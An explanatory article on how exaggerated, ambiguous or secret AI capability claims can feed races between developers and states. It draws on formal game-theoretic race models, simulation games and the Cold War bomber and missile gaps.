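# Exaggerated and ambiguous capability claims in the AI race

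## How capability claims can feed a race

Competitors in a technology race rarely see what a rival can do, so they act on estimates that can be wrong. In the late 1950s, American experts pressed for a rapid build-up of intercontinental missiles to close a supposed "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but a 1961 intelligence estimate counted four Soviet missiles against about forty American ones, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). On 1 September 2026, researchers at OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, and the company set teams of AI agents to work on the problems still open.

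The rumour was wrong about which problem had been solved. It went back to Levent Alpöge, an employee of the rival company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) later explained that they had settled a related question about fluids without viscosity. By the time OpenAI learned this, its own agents had solved the Millennium problem on fluid motion. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

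### From a capability to a rival's choice

A capability claim is any statement, demonstration or test score, public or private, about what an actor's technology can do. A capability estimate is what a competitor or government believes a rival can do or will soon be able to do. One side's technology affects the other side's conduct in four stages: the first side has some level of capability, it makes a claim about that capability or stays silent, the rival forms an estimate, and the rival chooses how much to spend and how much care to take over safety.

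A rival's response may not reflect what a developer can do. The developer can claim more capability than it has, and the rival can hear a garbled version of the claim, as OpenAI did, or estimate accurately but spend for some other reason. A company that thinks it has fallen behind may speed up (pursuit), or it may slow down or give up because the leader seems out of reach (discouragement). Only pursuit makes a race, in which each side speeds up because of what it believes the other is doing. Worst-case estimating, which means planning for the greatest capability a rival could have instead of the most likely level, favours pursuit because every doubt about the rival becomes a reason to hurry.

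The rival's response then becomes another capability claim. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to inform the world about the pace of AI progress, and its announcement gave every other developer something new to estimate.

For safety, the most important step is from estimating a rival's progress to choosing how to respond. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how a competitor's breakthrough announcement puts pressure on other companies to release quickly, often at the expense of planned safety evaluations. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support. Participants chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe option that could help them catch up. Those who lagged chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Risk preferences alone did not explain the pattern. However, people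 playing a game may behave differently from directors of an AI company, and the finding concerns participants' position in the race rather than false reports about it.

### Developers, governments and unreleased models

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The leading American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The American and Chinese governments compete with each other, and they also regulate the companies and buy from them. Independent evaluators depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

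Investors fund much of the AI race. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* attributes hundreds of billions of dollars in planned capital spending to the belief that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match people across most intellectual work, will gain a lasting strategic advantage. A developer that talks up its progress to investors may also alarm a rival. Others benefit when a rival looks strong. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the American technology industry used talk of a race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation.

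Most of the claims concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Rivals can try a model once its developer releases it, but they cannot try an internal model, which its developer uses or tests but has not released. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an internal model, in training since 28 August, that it called "significantly more capable" than its GPT‑6 Astra. Outsiders could not test that comparison, but they could check the proof, which OpenAI published along with a version for the proof-checking software Lean. They therefore had better evidence than usual about an internal model.

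The more common evidence is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. A high score doesn't show how well the model does other work. National comparisons have the same weakness on a larger scale. James Lewis of the think tank CEPA observes that there are so many statistics on AI, and so little agreement about which ones matter, that a clever selection can support any claim about which country leads.

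### Exaggeration, ambiguity and secrecy

An exaggeration is a claim that overstates what its maker's evidence supports, so an honest mistake does not count, even if it misleads a rival just as badly. Missy Cummings, an engineer then at Duke University, wrote in an essay for Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable* (2020) that companies had passed off human workers as scheduling chatbots and automatic transcription software. Cummings thought governments might do the same. A navy can show its progress by sending ships into foreign ports, but an audience at an AI demonstration may not be able to tell whether hidden people are doing the work. Rivals could then spend heavily trying to match a capability that nobody has.

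As a commercial parallel, she argued that inflated promises about driverless cars had fed a rush to be first to market, which had already consumed more than $100 billion. Some of that money would surely have been spent anyway, because the market for a working driverless car is enormous.

Silence or an ambiguous claim is consistent with both a weak and a strong capability, whether or not anyone intends it to be. Secrecy, the deliberate withholding of information, produces ambiguity only if rivals suspect that there is something to find. Rumours make rivals suspicious without giving them the facts. OpenAI formed a false estimate in September 2026, before the two mathematicians had published anything. Racing may also make the problem worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race will promote secrecy and so weaken public debate about the risks. More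 secrecy would also leave each side with poorer estimates of the other.

An accurate claim can also drive a race. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI did not publish its methods, but *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the release alone settled the main question of whether the approach would work at scale. Competitors redirected their efforts towards an approach they now knew was possible, and four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. Researchers had discussed the idea for years, however, so DeepSeek may well have started work before o1 appeared.

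### The security dilemma

A country that would rather not race may still respond to a rival's claim. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer often make other states less safe, and those states respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) cites an example of this reasoning in a 1903 British army memorandum about rival railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author argued that Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built a railway, and that if both built, both would have spent a good deal for no advantage. The memorandum favoured building, but Jervis pointed out that it left out the possibility that neither side would build.

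Jervis set out the logic with the Stag Hunt, a game that goes back to Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag, the outcome each of them likes best. A hunter who runs after a rabbit gets the rabbit, and anyone still waiting gets nothing. Suppose there are two hunters, and give the outcomes some illustrative values for one of them: 4 for sharing the stag, 3 for chasing a rabbit while the other waits, 2 if both chase rabbits, and 1 for waiting alone. If this hunter puts the probability that the other will stay at p, then

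value of staying = 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

value of leaving = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Staying is better only if p is above one half. So the hunt can fail just because one hunter's trust in the other drops from 60 to 40 per cent, even if the stag, the rabbits and what each hunter wants do not change.

In an arms competition, staying at one's post means restraint. News of a rival's advanced programme can lower p, the chance that the rival will also hold back, because the rival seems to have already gone after the rabbit. It can also make holding back alone more dangerous. If the value of waiting alone falls from 1 to −4, restraint is the better choice only when p is above 6/7, or about 86 per cent. American officials disagreed about this danger when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought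 a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Jervis wrote that decision makers act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they are.

All of this assumes that both sides prefer joint restraint to any other outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other game Jervis used, each player does best by arming while the other holds back. In a single round, arming is the better choice whatever the other does, so beliefs about the rival's intentions don't change the decision, though repeated play can make cooperation worthwhile. It therefore matters which game AI resembles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that even a purely self-interested state should refrain from racing if its opponents refrain. On that view, AI is closer to the Stag Hunt, where a mistaken belief that the other side is racing can start a race.

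### The dispute over the term "AI arms race"

People have long disputed whether "arms race" is the right name for this competition. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, rejected the phrase in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile, and that its largest effects on national power may come from civilian uses. He also applied the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two or more rivals to increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, by more than 10 per cent a year when 4 to 5 per cent is normal. American defence research on AI came to about $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the defence budget, so doubling it in a year would raise the total by less than 1 per cent.

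The figure is now old, but the argument about general purposes has held up better. Lewis adds a commercial version of it, arguing that dozens of companies competing for revenue and market share are different from two states stockpiling weapons.

Countries can start racing simply because they believe a race exists. Scharre warns that this perception could lead militaries to cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems. Horowitz and colleagues also questioned the "race" label but worried about what countries would do if they believed it. Scharre's clearest case of skipped tests is the V‑22 Osprey, a military aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, however, and a rival's progress is only one of many reasons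 organisations cut testing.

If belief in a race is enough to feed one, talk of a race carries its own risks. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) treated the dangers of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race. Arbel and Tokson connect the two: a government that believes in the race invests faster, and its rival reads the investment as a sign of aggressive intent. Contributors to a Cambridge University essay collection also feared that the framing could be self-fulfilling, as Computer Weekly reported in *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

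Observers disagree on how far this has gone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw several signs in 2025 that no full race to AGI was under way: governments invested relatively little in the most advanced systems, talent still moved between countries, and many developers let anyone download their models. An article in The Wire China also denied that China was racing towards AGI. But Ferguson wrote in June 2026 that two races were already in progress. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a country can hurry to build and use AI without aiming at AGI.

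### Separating causes from coincidences

When a burst of spending follows a false estimate, it is tempting to treat the estimate as the cause. Four questions test whether it was:

- Was the estimate wrong, judged by what the rival turned out to have?
- Did the decision makers believe it, or did they merely repeat it?
- Did they act because of it?
- Would they have acted anyway?

Evidence that a capability estimate fed a race can come from budgets, dates and private records. It can also come from shortened safety tests or changes to a developer's safety framework, its published policy on which safeguards it applies at which level of capability. What would have happened without the estimate is the hardest thing to establish, and the Cold War record gives reason for caution. *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) cites a classified study from the research institute RAND,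 completed in 1973, which found that the American and Soviet programmes responded to each other slowly and irregularly. An official American history, finished in 1981, also found only a loose connection. Soviet officials interviewed after the Cold War attributed their country's build-up mainly to its military-industrial commission, which wanted stable production. Costlow and colleagues have a stake in the matter because they want the United States to be free to strengthen its nuclear forces without fear of setting off a race. Their evidence does count against the idea that rivals react to each other automatically, but a particular false estimate could still have changed a particular budget.

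The OpenAI episode gives mixed answers. The estimate was wrong, and OpenAI believed it. After finishing its proof, the company offered Alpöge and Buckmaster a joint announcement, thinking that they had solved the same problem. OpenAI began work on the day it heard the rumour, but it gives two reasons for the effort, the rumour and the sudden improvement in its internal model. A company with such a model would probably have tried it on famous problems before long. OpenAI later moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes because its agents had just solved a related problem, not because of anything it had heard about a rival. The rumour most likely changed when the work started, and perhaps how much OpenAI spent on it. OpenAI says it kept the monitoring and isolation that it applies to all its frontier model evaluations.

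## What a rival's claim does to effort and safety in formal models

In a formal model, a researcher can change only what one competitor believes about another and hold everything else constant, which is impossible with real events such as the rumour that reached OpenAI in September 2026. The results describe what competitors with certain aims and beliefs would do if they reasoned correctly. Real developers may act very differently, but the results are still useful for finding out which conditions an argument about exaggeration depends on.

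### Skimping on safety to finish first

Several later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. In this model, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is how fast it could work without any precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

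A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between them. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the example of an enmity of 0.4, at which a team considers a rival's victory 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, the two are equally bad.

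The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, teams usually differ so much in ability that skimping on safety gains them little, but if μ is small, a team can often win just by dropping its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three states of knowledge. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at

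s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks that strong teams mostly don't need to take. With two teams, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), capped at 1. A disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which requires both teams to be weak.

If everybody knows everything, the leader's choice depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ:

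s = Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller.

The danger now comes from close races, even between two very capable teams. For two teams, the formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

| Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

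Teams are safest in every row when they know nothing about the field. Such a team has no reason to think that this particular race is close, while a leader who can see a rival just behind cannot be very cautious without risking the lead. Armstrong and colleagues called this an information hazard, meaning that people would be better off not knowing something true.

Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the model's parameters. When μ is large, two teams are less likely to both be weak than to be close in capability, so full knowledge is more dangerous. In the bottom row, where enmity is low and μ is small, knowing only one's own capability is more dangerous. Adding teams also makes full knowledge more dangerous, because the runner-up is then likely to be closer to the leader. With five teams instead of two, the 42 per cent in the top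 row rises to 67 per cent.

### Adding a false claim

Nobody lies in this model. The following example extends it to a leader that believes a false claim about its rival and otherwise behaves as it would with full knowledge.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5, the rival has 0.9, and the enmity between them is 0.8. If the leader chooses safety s, its score is 1.5 − s, and the rival can beat that only by lowering its own safety below s − 0.6. Winning would then be worth about s − 0.6 to the rival, while losing is worth 0.2s, since the rival still gets some value from the leader's success. The two are equal when s is 0.75. The leader chooses this level because the rival would overtake it at any higher level, and a lower one would add risk without any benefit. This safety level equals the leader's lead of 0.6 divided by the enmity of 0.8, and it leaves a 25 per cent risk of disaster.

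Now suppose the rival claims a capability of 1.3. The leader thinks its lead is only 0.2 and cuts its safety to 0.25. The risk of disaster rises from 25 to 75 per cent, although neither side's technology has changed.

The exaggeration hurts the rival, though. It still loses the race, and its expected payoff falls from 0.15 to 0.05 because the winner's AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. It would do much better to hide its strength. If it convinces the leader that its capability is only 0.7, the leader believes it is ahead by 0.8 and takes full precautions. The rival can then win with a safety level just under 0.4, for a payoff of about 0.4, and the risk of disaster is about 60 per cent. A developer that cares only about this race therefore has a reason to hide its capability and no reason to exaggerate it. If it exaggerates anyway, it must have a reason outside the model, such as its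 dealings with investors or customers, or a hope that the leader will give up.

The example assumes that the leader believes the claim. It also covers only exaggerations smaller than 0.6, since a larger one would make the leader think it was behind.

Lower enmity reduces the damage. Bova and colleagues studied a "windfall clause", a promise by developers to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Suppose both sides in the example pledge half of the prize, and each considers the donation 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. Under their formula, the effective enmity then falls from 0.8 to 0.5. A leader who knew the truth would take full precautions, and a leader who believed the exaggeration would choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.25.

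### Races that luck can decide

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score wins every time. Research is less predictable than that, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised the model to allow for luck. Two states with scores k₁ and k₂ compete, and the first wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

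where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. Suppose one state's score is higher by 0.1. Its chance of winning is about 52 per cent if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and 99 per cent if m is 50.

As decisiveness (m) grows without limit, the states' choices become the same as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If enmity is also high and capabilities vary widely enough, full knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge, as they found. In a less decisive race, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge. The switch comes at a decisiveness of 6 in the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44. Mutual ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge at any level of decisiveness.

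The reversal happens because, as luck matters more, states that know they are evenly matched restore their precautions faster than states that don't know their rival's position. Evenly matched states take fewer precautions because a tiny gain could settle the race, and they soon restore them once it no longer would. A state that doesn't know its rival's position isn't reacting to a close race in particular. If it is weak, it takes risks because it is probably behind, and a little more luck in the contest changes that calculation only slowly.

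The case for withholding information from rivals depends on how decisive a race in AI would be. Nobody has measured that, but claims can affect what people believe about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states will think a race more decisive when they expect rapid progress or feel certain about what the technology requires. In 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, physicists were still publishing important results on fission. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, a claim that a known method works could make a race more dangerous even if it gives no information about who is ahead.

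A different model gives a similar result. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026), two states choose between pausing work on superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost all economically relevant work) and racing towards it with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Confidence that superintelligence is feasible encourages racing. Moderate uncertainty makes pausing rational in a wider range of conditions, because neither state is sure that racing would succeed. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The result on uncertainty doesn't depend on the paper's assumption about how bad a catastrophe would be, but the overall case for a pause does.

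Emery-Xu and colleagues also use their model to explain why Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles backfired. In their account, Soviet leaders expected the United States to give up, as a state might if it could see that it was far behind. But the Americans could not see the missiles and only came to believe that they were probably weaker. In the model, a state that thinks itself weak takes more risks. This explanation is plausible but goes beyond what the model covers, because neither state in the model can send the other a message, and each forms its view of the other from a fixed range of possibilities. Explaining a boast that changes the rival's estimate, as Khrushchev's did, would require a different model.

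### Deliberate ambiguity

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Meirowitz and Sartori in which states keep their military capabilities private because secrecy gets them better bargaining terms, even when it makes war more likely. In an earlier model by Kydd, states with a reputation for weakness tend to arm in secret. Both models concern larger stocks of existing weapons, so neither includes the danger that a new technology fails because it was rushed.

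Emery-Xu and colleagues use South Africa's nuclear programme as their example of secrecy that avoided a race. South Africa refused international inspections of its reactors, and the United States became suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to it. South Africa still completed its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that no rival responded by starting its own programme because none knew how far South Africa had got. Few neighbouring states could have built a bomb in any case, which weakens the example.

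### Hidden progress and agreements to slow down

Concealment does a different kind of harm when competitors are trying to slow down together. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow the development of new capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking firms would do this voluntarily.

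Each firm in their model chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1 at every moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits rise with the capability of its own technology and fall with the capability of its rival's. The firms can "pace" by both developing at speed g, so that neither ever gets ahead of safety research. Each firm keeps to speed g because its rival would start racing if it didn't.

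Firms can respond only to what they see, and Fudenberg and Koh added a lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it, during which rivals cannot see it. A firm that secretly switches to full speed therefore builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices, where g is the speed of progress under safety research as a fraction of full speed. If g is one half and models stay internal for six months, the lead is three months of work at full speed. The rival can then race too, but it cannot erase that lead.

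How much the lag matters depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, pacing fails at any lag because racing is more profitable. If the danger is high enough, pacing can be sustained at any lag. In between, pacing works only up to a maximum lag. Suppose the disaster rate is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, and profits match those in one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations. The maximum lag is then 0.27 units of time at a disaster rate of 0.75, and 0.61 at a rate of 0.9. These units don't correspond to calendar time, but the increase shows that firms tolerate more secrecy when the risk of disaster is higher. Both firms may still race at any lag, since a firm that slows down alone may give its rival the lead.

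Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest embedding an evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models, in the company. An unsupported statement would not shorten the lag, because a cheating firm would give the same assurances as an honest one.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing about rivals increases danger. But their teams choose a safety level only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish each other later. This makes it useful to see what a rival is doing, in a way it isn't when there is only one round.

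### When progress discourages a rival

So far, a stronger rival has given a company more reason to hurry, but news of a rival's breakthrough can also lead it to give up. The news is evidence both that the goal is reachable and that the rival is closer to it. Suppose a company can spend 20 on a project with a prize of 100. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the technology is possible and, if so, a 50 per cent chance of getting there first. The expected prize is 25, which is more than the cost, so the company goes ahead. Then a rival demonstrates that the technology works. If the company now puts its chance of overtaking the rival at 30 per cent, the expected prize rises to 30 and it has more reason to invest than before. If it puts the chance at 10 per cent, the expected prize falls to 10, which is less than the cost, and it gives up.

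In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) likewise argues that news of progress spurs a follower to pursue the leader while it can still contest the market, and discourages it once the lead is insurmountable. Ding cites two other 2026 models that deal with discouragement. Kocourek and Kováč work out when a firm can stop a rival's research by revealing an interim breakthrough. In the model by Shao and colleagues, a milestone shows both that a project is feasible and that the announcer's lead has widened, and firms disclose milestones when the news discourages rivals more than it encourages them.

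*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a leader and a laggard who can each deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version, a wider gap between the two makes the race safer when enmity is low and more dangerous when it is high.

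A developer that exaggerates to scare off a competitor is therefore taking a risk. In the example above, the boast succeeds only if it pushes the competitor's estimate of its own chances below 20 per cent. If the estimate falls only to 30 per cent, the competitor will be convinced that the technology works and will be keener to compete.

### True warnings that speed up a rival

A company may also reveal progress without meaning to compete. In Ding's model, a laboratory finds evidence of a dangerous capability in its own AI and can warn the people who would have to defend against it, for example by repairing vulnerable software. Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview motivated the model. A competitor that hears the warning has a reason to be cautious, because it learns that the danger is real, but also a reason to hurry, because it infers that the laboratory is probably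 advanced.

In Ding's numerical example, 20 per cent of projects turn up a verifiable hazard. Of those projects, 70 per cent are at an advanced stage, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. The rival must decide whether to accelerate by bringing forward its next investment. If it does, it gains 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing otherwise. It loses 3 either way, and another 3 if the hazard is real, because rushing is then more dangerous. Without any news, accelerating would lose the rival 1.4 on average, so it keeps to its schedule. After a warning, accelerating is worthwhile if the chance that the laboratory is advanced is above 60 per cent.

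If every laboratory with a hazard had to report it, that chance would be 70 per cent and the rival would always accelerate. But reporting is voluntary, and advanced laboratories lose 3 if they are pursued, while the others lose 1. They also lose an amount that varies between 0 and 12 from checking and preparing the report. Many of them stay silent, so a warning is weaker evidence of progress than it would be if reporting were mandatory.

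In equilibrium, the rival accelerates after only some warnings. If it accelerated after every warning, too few advanced laboratories would report for pursuit to be worthwhile, but if it never did, enough would report to make pursuit worthwhile again. How often it accelerates depends on a laboratory's total return from reporting, which includes the benefit of a lower accident risk and any outside reward, such as a subsidy. Ding compares total returns of 4 and 7.

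| | Return of 4 | Return of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a hazard | 18% | 33% |
| Other laboratories that report a hazard | 28% | 50% |
| Chance that a laboratory issuing a warning is advanced | 60% | 61% |
| Chance that the rival accelerates after a warning | 61% | 100% |
| Change in accident probability, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 |

The larger reward prompts many more warnings and makes the world less safe. Each warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders act on it, but adds 4 points if the rival accelerates in response. If the rival accelerates after 61 per cent of warnings (the pursuit rate), a warning slightly reduces the risk on average. The break-even rate is 75 per cent, and at 100 per cent each warning adds 1 point of risk.

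The totals in the table are small because only 4.2 per cent of projects produce a warning at the lower return and 7.7 per cent at the higher one. Ding chose the parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their size.

An outside observer could easily miss the problem, because the warnings are as accurate as before and the share of them that comes from advanced laboratories has hardly changed. Only the rival's behaviour is different. Ding shows that if rivals face different costs, this share rises with the reward, but by less than it would if rivals did not react.

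Ding proves that voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident when the laboratory gets no outside reward for issuing them. An accident harms the laboratory too, so if it is willing to pay for a report and accept pursuit by its rival solely to reduce that risk, the reduction must be larger than the risk that pursuit adds. In the example, the return without a subsidy is only 0.75, the rival accelerates after 11 per cent of warnings, and the accident probability falls by 0.020 points. A modest subsidy of 1.725 increases that reduction to 0.039 points, but larger subsidies erode it. The proof does not cover a laboratory that gains customers or publicity from a warning, since those are outside rewards too. It also fails if the warning protects the laboratory's own users while the rival's haste endangers other people.

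A confidential channel changes the results much more than a subsidy. Suppose a laboratory with a total return of 4 can report to defenders without the rival finding out, instead of warning publicly. The private report reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers the accident probability by 2 points instead of 3 and gives the laboratory a return of 3.75. With this option available, the rival pursues after 8 per cent of public warnings, down from 61 per cent.

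The reason is that advanced laboratories can now choose between public and private reporting. Going public adds 0.25 to their payoff, and being pursued by the rival lowers it by 3. If the rival accelerated after more than 8 per cent of public warnings, every advanced laboratory would report privately. Public warnings would then come only from the other laboratories, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report end up doing so privately. Total reporting also rises, to 31 per cent of advanced laboratories with a hazard and 33 per cent of the others. The fall in accident probability grows more than sixfold, from 0.024 to 0.159 points.

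All of this assumes that private reports stay private. Only advanced laboratories use the channel, so a rival who saw a leaked report would learn that the sender is advanced, which is worse than what the rival learns from a public warning.

### Warnings that nobody can check

Every warning in Ding's model is true, and the rival knows it. Fact-checking would therefore not remove the pressure to race, which comes from a correct inference. A laboratory could exaggerate only if it could issue a warning without evidence. Ding does not model that case, but the same numbers can be used to estimate roughly what would change.

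Suppose some warnings come from laboratories that have found no hazard. Only 10 per cent of such laboratories are advanced, so a rival that accelerates loses 2 on average after a false warning, but gains 1 after a true warning from a randomly chosen laboratory. If more than a third of warnings were false, a rival that knew this would do better to ignore them all. Widespread exaggeration would then slow the race down. It would also do harm, because defenders would have the same reason to ignore warnings, and the repairs that made true warnings worthwhile might not happen.

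A rival that plans for the worst case treats every warning as if it came from an advanced laboratory, so it expects to gain 4 by accelerating and always accelerates. At a return of 4, only 8 per cent of advanced laboratories with a hazard would then report it, along with 25 per cent of the others. Fewer than half of the warnings would come from advanced laboratories, so the rival would usually be responding to a lead that did not exist. Even if all the warnings were true, they would raise the accident probability by about 0.027 points instead of lowering it by 0.024.

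In these models, false claims do the most damage when a rival believes them or cannot risk disbelieving them. A rival that knows how often others exaggerate can discount their claims.

### Secrecy in the Intelligence Rising games

Players in a simulation don't have to reason as perfectly as the competitors in a formal model. In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, teams representing the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies compete to develop transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Each turn, the teams act without knowing the others' choices. They can also keep their policies or research secret, and the facilitator then works out the results privately.

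Most teams secretly used underhand tactics while publicly criticising others for unethical behaviour. One tactic was for a company to sign a treaty against advancing the most capable AI before the safety research was complete, then continue the work in secret. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and in those games teams often defected. The lag that Fudenberg and Koh describe makes this kind of cheating attractive.

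Even when the companies made all of their research public, they almost always ended up competing to advance as fast as possible. Companies spent much effort persuading governments that safety was important, but often neglected it internally. In almost every game, the facilitators explicitly offered teams the chance to delay deploying their most advanced system because of imminent safety concerns, but no team took it.

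Players also learned about rivals by stealing from them. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) or research secrets was among the most frequent events. In quite a few games, the side that had fallen behind discovered that the leader was close to its goal and attacked to stop it. The patterns that the facilitators reported do not include the discouragement that economists describe, in which the laggard gives up. However, the players faced a rival who might dominate the world, which is a greater threat than a company faces when it loses a market.

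The games are weak evidence about how often any of this would happen. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators designed the game, ran it, supplied the observations and co-wrote the paper. The facilitators filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players worked on AI or were training to, and the conference games all drew players from the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is widespread.

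The rules also encouraged some of the behaviour. They included secret actions and victory conditions, and in some games the facilitator privately asked each party to a treaty whether it wanted to defect. A player who breaks a promise in the last turn also faces no later consequences in the game.

Most importantly, nobody compared games with hidden capabilities to matching games with visible ones. The facilitators saw that players hid things and that races followed, but they could not tell whether the same players would have raced just as hard if everyone's capabilities had been visible.

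## The bomber gap and the missile gap

Between 1955 and 1961, American officials twice came to believe that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in weapons that could reach American cities. The first scare was about long-range bombers and the second about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The United States has since declassified many of its forecasts, so historians can compare them with what the Soviet Union built.

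Both scares developed in much the same way. Soviet leaders showed off a new weapon or boasted about it, and American intelligence agencies had almost no way to count weapons inside a closed country. Analysts therefore based their estimates on judgements about what the Soviet Union could build and ought to want.

### Ten bombers over Moscow

In 1955 the Soviet air force flew its new heavy bomber, which Western analysts called the Bison, past a reviewing stand in Moscow. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of the agency's early work on Soviet strategy, the same ten aircraft apparently flew past in different formations, which made them look like at least 20. An air force never has all its aircraft ready to fly, so analysts assumed the fleet could number up to 40. The ten were probably all the Bisons that existed. Michael Krepon's *The Bomber Gap* (Arms Control Wonk,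 2012) gives a more dramatic version, with six passes and 60 sightings.

The larger error came from projecting the fleet forward. In 1954 the agencies had expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. After the display they concluded that mass production had already begun. In March 1956 they estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons and 35 propeller-driven Bears, and forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. Soviet factories would have had to add about 15 heavy bombers a month to reach those numbers. Boeing was then building about six a month of the B-52, the nearest American equivalent of the Bison.

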